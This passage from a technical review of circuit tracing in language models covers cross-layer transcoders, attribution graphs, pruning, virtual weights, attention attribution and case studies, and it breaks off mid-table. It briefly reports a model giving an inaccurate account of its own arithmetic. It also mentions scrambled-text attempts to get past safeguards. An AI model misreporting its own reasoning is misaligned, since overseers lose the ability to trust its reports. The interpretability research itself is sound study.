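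Ameisen and colleagues kept the same basic calculation but replaced the per-layer transcoders with a CLT, added error nodes, and pruned the graph as a whole instead of one path at a time.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has a layer of features for each MLP layer in the model. With *x*_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features in that layer are

*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*_enc,ℓ *x*_ℓ)

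JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold, and otherwise turns it into zero. The CLT then estimates the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up contributions from the features in that layer and all earlier ones:

*ŷ*_ℓ = *W*_dec,1→ℓ *a*_1 + *W*_dec,2→ℓ *a*_2 + … + *W*_dec,ℓ→ℓ *a*_ℓ

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so it can contribute something different at each one.

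As with an SAE, the loss combines a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, here summed over all layers. With *y*_ℓ for the real MLP output, and *i* running over the features in a layer, it is

Σ_ℓ ‖*ŷ*_ℓ − *y*_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(*c* · ‖*W*_dec,i‖ · *a*_i)

The tanh function rises towards 1 and then flattens out, so once a feature is clearly active, making it more active adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features. The penalty also includes the size of the feature's decoder vectors, ‖*W*_dec,i‖, because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

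The shorter chains that a CLT produces are easier to read, but they can leave out steps that the original model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them all with features at layer 1, so its graph doesn't show whether the original model passes the information along step by step.

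The extra decoder vectors also mean that CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

### How much of the model the features capture

One way to test a CLT is to run the replacement model by itself and compare its predictions with the original's. Ameisen and colleagues tested a CLT of 10 million features, their largest for an 18-layer research model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*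 reports a token accuracy of 59% for an independently trained CLT on GPT-2 Small.

Errors accumulate in this test because each layer receives input that earlier errors have already changed. An easier test gives the CLT the original model's activity at every layer and measures how well it reproduces the MLP outputs. The average error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235 features active per token.

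These averages can hide large differences between layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. With ten active features allowed per layer, the CLT left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, but less than 4% in the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that abstract features are common in middle layers, so the fit may be poorest around intermediate steps such as "Texas".

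Zhuo and colleagues then shared a single budget of 360 active features per token across all layers. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Sharing the budget reduced the unexplained variance only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. A JumpReLU version did worse, at 32.17%, even though it had 452 active features. However, it did not use Ameisen and colleagues' tanh sparsity penalty, so the result is weak evidence about their recipe. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, though it needed more tuning.

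### The local replacement model

A copy that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to what the original did on a particular prompt. Before they build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues therefore adapt the replacement model to the prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its activity.
2. They replace each MLP layer with CLT features. At every layer and token position, they add an error term, *e*_ℓ = *y*_ℓ − *ŷ*_ℓ, which makes up the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate.
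3. They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their recorded values.
4. They freeze the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to rescale it, in the same way.

The result is the local replacement model. On this prompt, its activations and logits are identical to the original's.

The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. Even if the CLT had learned nothing, the error terms would supply the entire MLP output and the match would still be perfect. It's more useful to measure how much of the MLP output comes from the features and how much comes from the error terms.

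Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Changing a feature leaves the error terms and attention patterns fixed in the local replacement model, but could change them in the original model. Researchers therefore test hypotheses drawn from the graph by perturbing the original model.

### Why the connections become linear

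In the original model, one feature's contribution to another is hard to measure because the effects don't simply add up. The MLP neurons are nonlinear, the attention patterns depend on the text, and the normalisation depends on everything in the residual stream at that position.

The local replacement model removes these complications by replacing the neurons with features and holding the attention patterns and denominators constant. The only operations between one feature and the next are then addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so if a feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to a later feature also doubles. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold inside each feature.

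In the graph, a feature that is active at two token positions has a node at each. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*_s × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*_s is the source's activation on this prompt. The weight *w* is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. Its formula is

*w*(*s* → *t*) = Σ_ℓ *d*_s,ℓ · *J*_ℓ *e*_t

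The sum runs over the layers from the source's layer up to the one just before the target's. The source writes the vector *d*_s,ℓ at layer ℓ for each unit of activation, and *e*_t is the target's encoder vector.

The matrix *J*_ℓ adds up all the routes from layer ℓ to the target. At each layer along a route, the information either stays at its token position or moves to another through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the recorded attention weight. If the information stays at one position and we ignore the rescaling, each term is a dot product of a decoder and an encoder vector, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler version on Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model that accepts images and text.

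An edge includes only direct effects, which pass through no other feature. Indirect effects appear as paths of two or more edges.

Because the connections are linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that JumpReLU compares with its threshold. Some transcoders also add a constant bias. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that these edge values are exact only if we take the attention patterns and denominators as given. The graph therefore shows what information attention moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

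One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it. Computing time grows with the number of active features, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the outputs and calculate edges only for the most influential features.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a "Texas" feature has three inputs on the Dallas prompt.

| Input to "Texas" | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of input |
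|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| "State" feature | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The weight of 0.6 might be a sum. If the "Dallas" feature writes to each of three layers below the "Texas" feature, those writes might contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The edges add up to 2.0, so the pre-activation of "Texas" is 2.0, assuming no bias. If its threshold is 1.0, the feature is active at 2.0. To get the last column, we divide each edge by the total.

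Although "Dallas" has a share of 0.60, removing it would switch "Texas" off completely rather than weaken it by 60%. The pre-activation would fall to 0.8, which is below the threshold.

Now suppose the output "Austin" gets 0.70 of its input from "Texas", 0.20 from a "say a capital" feature, and 0.10 directly from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" through "Texas" is the product of the shares along the path:

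0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

Adding the direct edge gives a total influence of 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52. In this example, the two-step route contributes about four times as much as the direct edge.

### Influence through the whole graph

A real graph has too many paths to add up one by one, so Ameisen and colleagues use matrices. They make a matrix *A* with a row for each target and a column for each source, and fill it with the shares. In the example, the entry in the "Austin" row and "Dallas" column is 0.10, the share for the direct edge.

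Multiplying *A* by itself gives the influence along all paths of two edges. The entry for "Austin" and "Dallas" in *A*² is 0.42. *A*³ covers paths of three edges, and so on. The total influence is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The shortcut on the right works like the formula for a geometric series: if we multiply *I* + *A* + *A*² + … by *I* − *A*, every term except *I* cancels. The series also comes to an end, because edges only lead forward through the model and no path can loop. In the example, *A*³ is zero and the entry in *B* is 0.52. If the graph has several possible outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average a node's influence on them, weighted by each output's probability.

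Some edges are negative because one feature can suppress another. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges before calculating the shares, so a feature's inputs of +1.5 and −0.5 get shares of 0.75 and 0.25. A node with a high influence score therefore matters to the calculation but may not favour the answer. Researchers have to check the signed edges to see whether it does.

### Measuring how complete a graph is

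Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on features rather than errors.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. Suppose the "Dallas", "state" and "say a capital" features in the example get all their input from tokens. The error node then influences "Austin" only through "Texas", by 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105, so the replacement score is 0.895.

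The completeness score is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. "Texas" would count as 0.85 complete and "Austin" as 1.

The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because errors build up along a path. If each of three steps gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9³, or about 0.73, of the influence traces back to the tokens. On the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", the CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. By this measure, 39% of the influence on the answer came from parts of the computation that the CLT did not capture.

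Both scores improve as CLTs get larger, though with diminishing returns. They also improve when the CLT reconstructs the model's activity more accurately, as Zhuo and colleagues found.

### Pruning the graph

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Most edges contribute very little to the output, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps. They first rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges and keep those that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

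The first threshold matters a great deal, as shown below for the text "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completed with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to study but lowers its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Completeness falls because Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors, adding each one's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position.

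Pruning can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. In the invented example, the default threshold would remove at least the "state" feature and the error node. "Dallas" would then be the only visible source of "Texas", although it supplied 0.60 of the input. A researcher who wants to know everything that activated a particular feature needs the unpruned graph.

An alternative to heavy pruning is to train a CLT with fewer active features, which produces a smaller graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that combining the two works best. They recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

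### Reading a pruned graph

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers label the features and group similar ones into supernodes. Grouping is necessary partly because features are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some, so a "say 'during'" step in a graph would have to be a group of features.

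The researchers tried to automate the grouping of features, for example by clustering those with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method covered all the cases they needed. People therefore choose the groups partly by judgement, and their choices affect how convincing a simplified diagram looks.

In the graph for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position. These activate a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit for "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym or just after an initial N also contribute.

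"National" has very little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. A node with little influence can therefore mean that a word hardly mattered, or that it mattered in a way the method does not measure.

Features that are inactive on a prompt do not appear in its graph. This is a problem when the model's answer depends on one feature keeping another inactive. Researchers can look for such cases by comparing two similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and adding to the graph the features active on only one of them.

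Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did on a single run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### When error nodes hide the mechanism

An error node can have edges to later features, so a researcher can see that it helped activate "Texas". But nobody can label it, and it has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to it ends there.

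Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this made the graph useless for their purpose. They asked a model to write an office macro that would search for files and extract passwords, but scrambled the letters and capitalization in the request. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active where its reply began, and the researchers wanted to find out which part of the request had activated them. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal any further back.

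The model must have extracted enough information from the scrambled words to refuse, but the CLT did not represent most of that processing as features, probably because such text is rare in CLT training data. A CLT that covers ordinary text well on average may therefore still miss much of the processing on unusual prompts, including many attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Such failures also occur with unscrambled text. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many graphs, error nodes are so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits. A researcher should check how much influence comes from error nodes before relying on a graph, especially if a central feature gets much of its input from them.

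### circuit-tracer and the models it covers

Researchers outside Anthropic can make these graphs with circuit-tracer, a free software library. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it with the research group Decode, according to the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library works.

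The user chooses a model and a set of transcoders and enters a prompt. The library calculates the graph's edges, starting from the most likely next tokens. It uses just enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It then prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the user can label features, group them and look at the text that activates them. To test a hypothesis, the user can change features and rerun the model. Unlike earlier feature-circuit software, the library needs only one prompt, with no dataset or specially designed score.

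Hanna and colleagues used it to reproduce the Dallas result on Gemma-2-2B, including the effect of replacing "Texas" features with "California" features. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 2.5 million features.

Neuronpedia runs the tool on its website, so people can make graphs without writing code. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025. At that time, the site limited prompts to 64 tokens, according to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). Long prompts are difficult for the method in general because every extra token adds active features.

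The main restriction is that someone must first train transcoders for every MLP layer in the model. A third party uploaded a version of *circuit-tracer* to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and in May 2026 its page there listed the following transcoder sets.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | Yes | Yes, in two sizes |
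| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Yes | None listed |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Yes | None listed |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | None listed | Yes |

Other groups have filled some of the gaps. Zhuo and colleagues released their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base in November 2026, and Hansen points to other public CLTs for Qwen-3 models that work with circuit-tracer. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could also generate graphs with attention nodes for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model.

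Most of the larger models in the table have only per-layer transcoders, which usually give longer paths and lower replacement scores than CLTs. Researchers can also skip transcoders and build a graph from the model's own neurons, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does for Gemma-3 27B.

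## Evidence from weights and attention: connections beyond one prompt's graph

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed. Researchers use the model's weights to find connections that hold more generally, and they trace attention patterns back to features to explain them.

### Virtual weights and interference

When two features are active at the same token position, part of the edge between them depends on a fixed link through the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues call the strength of this link a virtual weight. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, it is

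*V*(*s* → *t*) = (Σ_ℓ *d*_s,ℓ) · *e*_t

The sum is over the decoder vectors that *s* writes at its own layer and at every later layer before the target's, and *e*_t is the target's encoder vector. This is the weight in the edge formula without the routes through attention heads. Apart from the model's rescaling, it is the same on every prompt.

Much of a table of virtual weights is noise, which keeps it from being a usable wiring diagram of the whole replacement model. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap by accident, which researchers call interference. For example, a feature for chess openings and one for tax law might have a large virtual weight between them even if they never activate on the same text.

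Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Some connected it to related features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

### Correcting for co-activation

One remedy is to scale each virtual weight by how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

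corrected weight = *V*(*s* → *t*) × E[*a*_s *a*_t] / E[*a*_t]

where *a*_s and *a*_t are the two activations and E is the average over a large body of text. The factor on the right is the source's average activation, counting most heavily the tokens on which the target is most active. If the two features never occur together, it is zero. With invented numbers:

0.9 × 0 = 0 (a large weight between features that never co-occur)

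0.1 × 3 = 0.3 (a small weight between features that often do)

After this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense, and the link to ultimate frisbee remained.

The correction can also go too far. Many feature pairs with tiny virtual weights got large corrected weights only because the features respond to similar text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues object in *Circuit Insights* (2025) that the result depends on the choice of dataset, which removes part of the reason for using weights.

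A bigger problem is that the correction can delete inhibitory connections. Suppose a feature for a famous person always keeps a "can't answer" feature inactive through a virtual weight of −0.9. The two features are never active together, so the factor is zero and the correction deletes the connection responsible for the inhibition.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the set of features. For two-digit addition, they kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. This filter does not require any two features to be active together, so it can keep inhibitory links. But the filter needs a narrow task, and they found general connections mostly hard to understand.

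### Writing descriptions from weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use weights to describe features without collecting activating text. Their method, WeightLens, relies on the assumption that a real connection stands out from interference. It compares a transcoder feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens whose match is at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. It also finds earlier features with unusually strong virtual weights to the feature and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

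WeightLens produced descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions helped a language model write text that activates the feature at least as well as activation-based labels did, but they did worse on a test of whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated text. WeightLens mostly describes features that respond to particular words, and it misses triggers that depend on context. Neuronpedia's labels were also poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe.

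The same team built CircuitLens for features that depend on context. It traces each activation back through the attention heads to the earlier words that contributed to it. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B activates on varied nouns with no obvious pattern. The words that contributed through attention included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", so the feature seems to respond to things the text has already mentioned or treats as known. A list of the activating nouns would not have shown this. CircuitLens still needs a dataset, as well as a language model to write the description, and it uses the attention patterns without explaining them.

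In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested weight-based descriptions of features by removing features from the model. They looked for SAE features whose weights point to a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met this criterion, although that share depends on the researchers' choice of cutoffs. They then removed features of this kind from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the prompts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, this changed the logit of the predicted token more than removing a matched feature did. The weights therefore predicted an effect on the output, at least where the feature was strongly active.

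### Training for fewer connections

Part of the clutter arises because researchers usually train each layer's SAE separately. A concept with one feature in one layer may therefore have five in the next, with a connection to each.

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) measured how many connections between a pair of SAEs are needed to preserve the model's predictions. They ranked the connections by importance, removed more and more of them, and recorded how far the predictions moved from the original ones. The absolute score is the area under this curve, so a lower score means that fewer connections are needed to keep the predictions close to the original ones. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections.

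The team also proposed Staircase SAEs, in which each layer can reuse the features of all earlier layers. On a four-layer toy model, Staircase SAEs placed on either side of a whole transformer block scored 63% better than standard SAEs on the relative score but 29% worse on the absolute score. The two disagree because the relative score divides by the number of possible connections, and the Staircase design allows many more of them, about 20 times as many at the last block. The design can therefore look sparse even when the model uses more connections than it would with standard SAEs. The absolute score matters more to someone who has to follow a circuit.

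The results were better when the SAEs were on either side of the MLP alone. In that setup, the Staircase design improved the absolute score by 19% and the relative score by 60%. The relative score improved by 38.7% on GPT-2 Small.

A stricter approach trains a CLT with an on-or-off mask over its virtual weights, so that two features are either always connected or never connected. The mask can keep negative weights because it does not depend on co-activation. However, it needs an entry for every pair of features, so its size grows with the square of the number of features. The approach also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it does not explain them.

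### When attention is the interesting step

Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which fixed attention patterns make a graph almost useless. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This edge shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model picked that word over the others.

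In the other example, the model is asked what year the Second World War ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. The model must somehow have recognised 1945 as correct, but the graph leaves that step out because it affected the answer by changing where the model attended.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

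Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. An attention head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position it could draw on. The dot product of the two is the attention score, and a higher score means more attention. With *x*_q and *x*_k for the residual stream at the two positions, and *W*_QK for a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights,

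score = *x*_qᵀ *W*_QK *x*_k

An SAE lets researchers write each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features. If feature *i* is active on the query side and feature *j* on the key side, their term is

*a*_i × *a*_j × (*v*_iᵀ *W*_QK *v*_j)

where *v*_i and *v*_j are the features' decoder vectors. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3 and the number in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A pair can also lower the score, and if either feature is inactive the pair contributes nothing. Together with the terms for the biases and errors, the pairs add up to the exact score.

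Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which heads carried each edge in the graph. In a graph built from transcoders, information can pass through several heads between two features, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They avoided this by using SAEs at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each route includes at most one head. They could then calculate each head's share of an edge, which they call its head loading. But they lost the linear treatment of MLP layers that transcoders allow, so the MLP parts of the graph may apply only to the prompt under study.

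### What the pairs showed

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" to the answer had high scores because they generally attend to names and because features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active at both positions. Other heads had earlier moved that information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

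In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features on option B, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. The researchers weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, and report that the results supported this mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs coming from other words.

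The researchers also used the method to study how the model answers yes or no to the statements that a banana is yellow and that a banana is red. They had guessed that the model would work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the statement, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, while discordance heads did so when they did not match. Changing one "yellow" feature and one "red" feature in the query-side input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish true sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from false ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

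Here the "yellow" feature affected the answer by changing which heads attended to "banana". Neither the label "yellow" nor a graph with fixed attention would reveal this role.

### The cost of tracing attention

The most obvious difficulty is the number of feature pairs. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to check for a single head at those positions. A list that covers all prompts requires considering far more. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) used SAEs with 24,576 features on GPT-2 Small, which gives about 604 million possible pairs. Its method cuts these to 10,000 candidates for each attention feature it describes, then ranks them by their weights or gradients.

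The scores also explain only part of why a head attends to a word. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among all the positions it can see, so it may attend to "Sally" partly because other words scored low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those words' scores too, but they have to search by hand for the ones that matter.

### Newer ways to trace attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced the number of connections by changing the model. They gave GPT-2 extra training that penalised attention between tokens, until only 0.22% of the possible links remained active. The model's prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. They then trained CLTs on both the original and sparse models and compared ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times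 fewer heads in the sparse model. Attributing attention in one graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five attention heads accounted for most of the route to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The features behind these five heads' attention agreed with what Kamath and colleagues had found for a similar prompt in French. However, the sparse model had been retrained, so the original may reach the same answer through a more complicated circuit.

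Another option is to replace the attention layers with sparse units, much as transcoders replace the MLP layers. One reason is that a model may spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, which makes each head hard to interpret by itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced such a replacement, called Lorsa, and combined it with transcoders in a two-layer model. This recovered the circuit for repeating an earlier sequence, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, but the model was too simple to show much else.

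When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had reproduced attention tracing on open models. Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B now include it, using Lorsa units made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University as the attention nodes. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the units' release to April 2026. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can select one of these nodes and see which pairs of features contributed most to it. This is much more convenient than inspecting heads one at a time. But Kamath and colleagues had tried a similar replacement for attention layers and decided against it, because errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

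Two further studies break down the attention computation itself. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, including some for categories of meaning. They can then attribute an attention score to these parts, which are far fewer than the possible feature pairs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weight matrices into small components and traces attributions between them. In one example, key components respond to opening brackets, while a query component gets part of its input from an earlier attention layer that carried information about a closing bracket. The query thus seems to depend on two attention layers in sequence.

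Liu and Deng inferred attention roles directly from the weights. They multiplied each SAE feature's decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer to find features that should strongly affect where a head attends. Removing these features from prompts on which they were active changed the head's attention more than removing a matched feature did in at least 88% of comparisons. This confirms that the features influence the heads, but not that the calculation pairs the right features with each other. In the calculation, every feature in the SAE competes for attention, including features that never appear in the same text, so interference can affect it too.

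### Which claims still depend on the prompt

A virtual weight is evidence of how one feature tends to affect another. If the "Dallas" feature has a large positive weight to the "Texas" feature, then in the replacement model it increases the input to "Texas" whenever it is active at the same position. Whether "Texas" then activates depends on its other inputs and its threshold. If the two features are at different positions, it also depends on where the model attends.

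Query-key pairs support a different claim, that a feature matters because it directs attention. The weight between two features in a given head is fixed, but their effect on attention depends on how active both are and on the attention scores of all the other words. The finding that aunt-or-uncle features drew attention to "Sally" is therefore about that prompt. Kamath and colleagues name each head after what it does on the prompt they are studying, and don't expect it to do only that on other prompts.

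Researchers have to compare many prompts to make broader claims. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest developing automatic ways to merge the graphs of related prompts. A merged graph for questions about state capitals could show whether the step through the state recurs. Researchers would still have to measure on the Dallas prompt how much of the answer "Austin" came through "Texas" and how much came through the shortcut from "Dallas".

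## Evidence from case studies: what tracing revealed that labels did not

Researchers have used attribution graphs mainly in case studies of a few prompts. Several of the cases below come from Lindsey and colleagues, who report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does on those prompts.

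A case study can show that a feature's role on a particular prompt differed from its label, but we can't tell from a collection of such cases how often this happens.

The team labelled and grouped the features before they saw the results of their interventions, and they tried to choose which cases to study before running the interventions. This made it less likely that a case would be dropped because a test failed. But they did not register their hypotheses in advance, so we have only their judgement that they would not have guessed the mechanisms without the graphs.

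### Addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. One of the features involved also activated on ordinary text, usually just before a number ending in 5, so the team took it for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

Addition makes it possible to check a feature's label thoroughly. The team ran all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. One feature was active when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9, whereas a feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active on 2+3 and 7+8. It worked like one entry in a memorised addition table, and it activated a separate feature for sums ending in 5.

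The graph showed this lookup as part of one of several parallel paths. One path worked out the last digit, and another estimated the size of the answer by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". Together, a number near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph contained the lookup and rough-size features.

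There is a mathematical reason for the lookup step. Suppose a feature reads directly from features for the two numbers. Its pre-activation is then a sum of separate contributions from each number. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the pre-activation for *a* + *b*, then

*p*(1, 4) + *p*(2, 3) = *p*(1, 3) + *p*(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which do not add up to 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an earlier layer of features that respond to particular combinations.

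The interventions mostly supported the two paths, though the paths explain the broad effect of an intervention better than the exact answer. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9 in 59, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

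Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active in text with no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. They could not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

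A lookup feature's role also depends on how the model uses its result. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 pushed the model towards outputting 9. They also helped activate features that used 9 as a step towards the correct answer, 27.

### Known and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model replied that it could not find a record of him. The graph linked this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names activated this group, and so did features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant. The model therefore seems to assume by default that it can't answer.

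When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". To do so, it had to override its default reply, and the features for that reply were inactive or only weakly active. Someone looking at the active features would see Jordan, sports and basketball, and might conclude that these alone explain the answer.

The following invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0.

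| Input to "can't answer" | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
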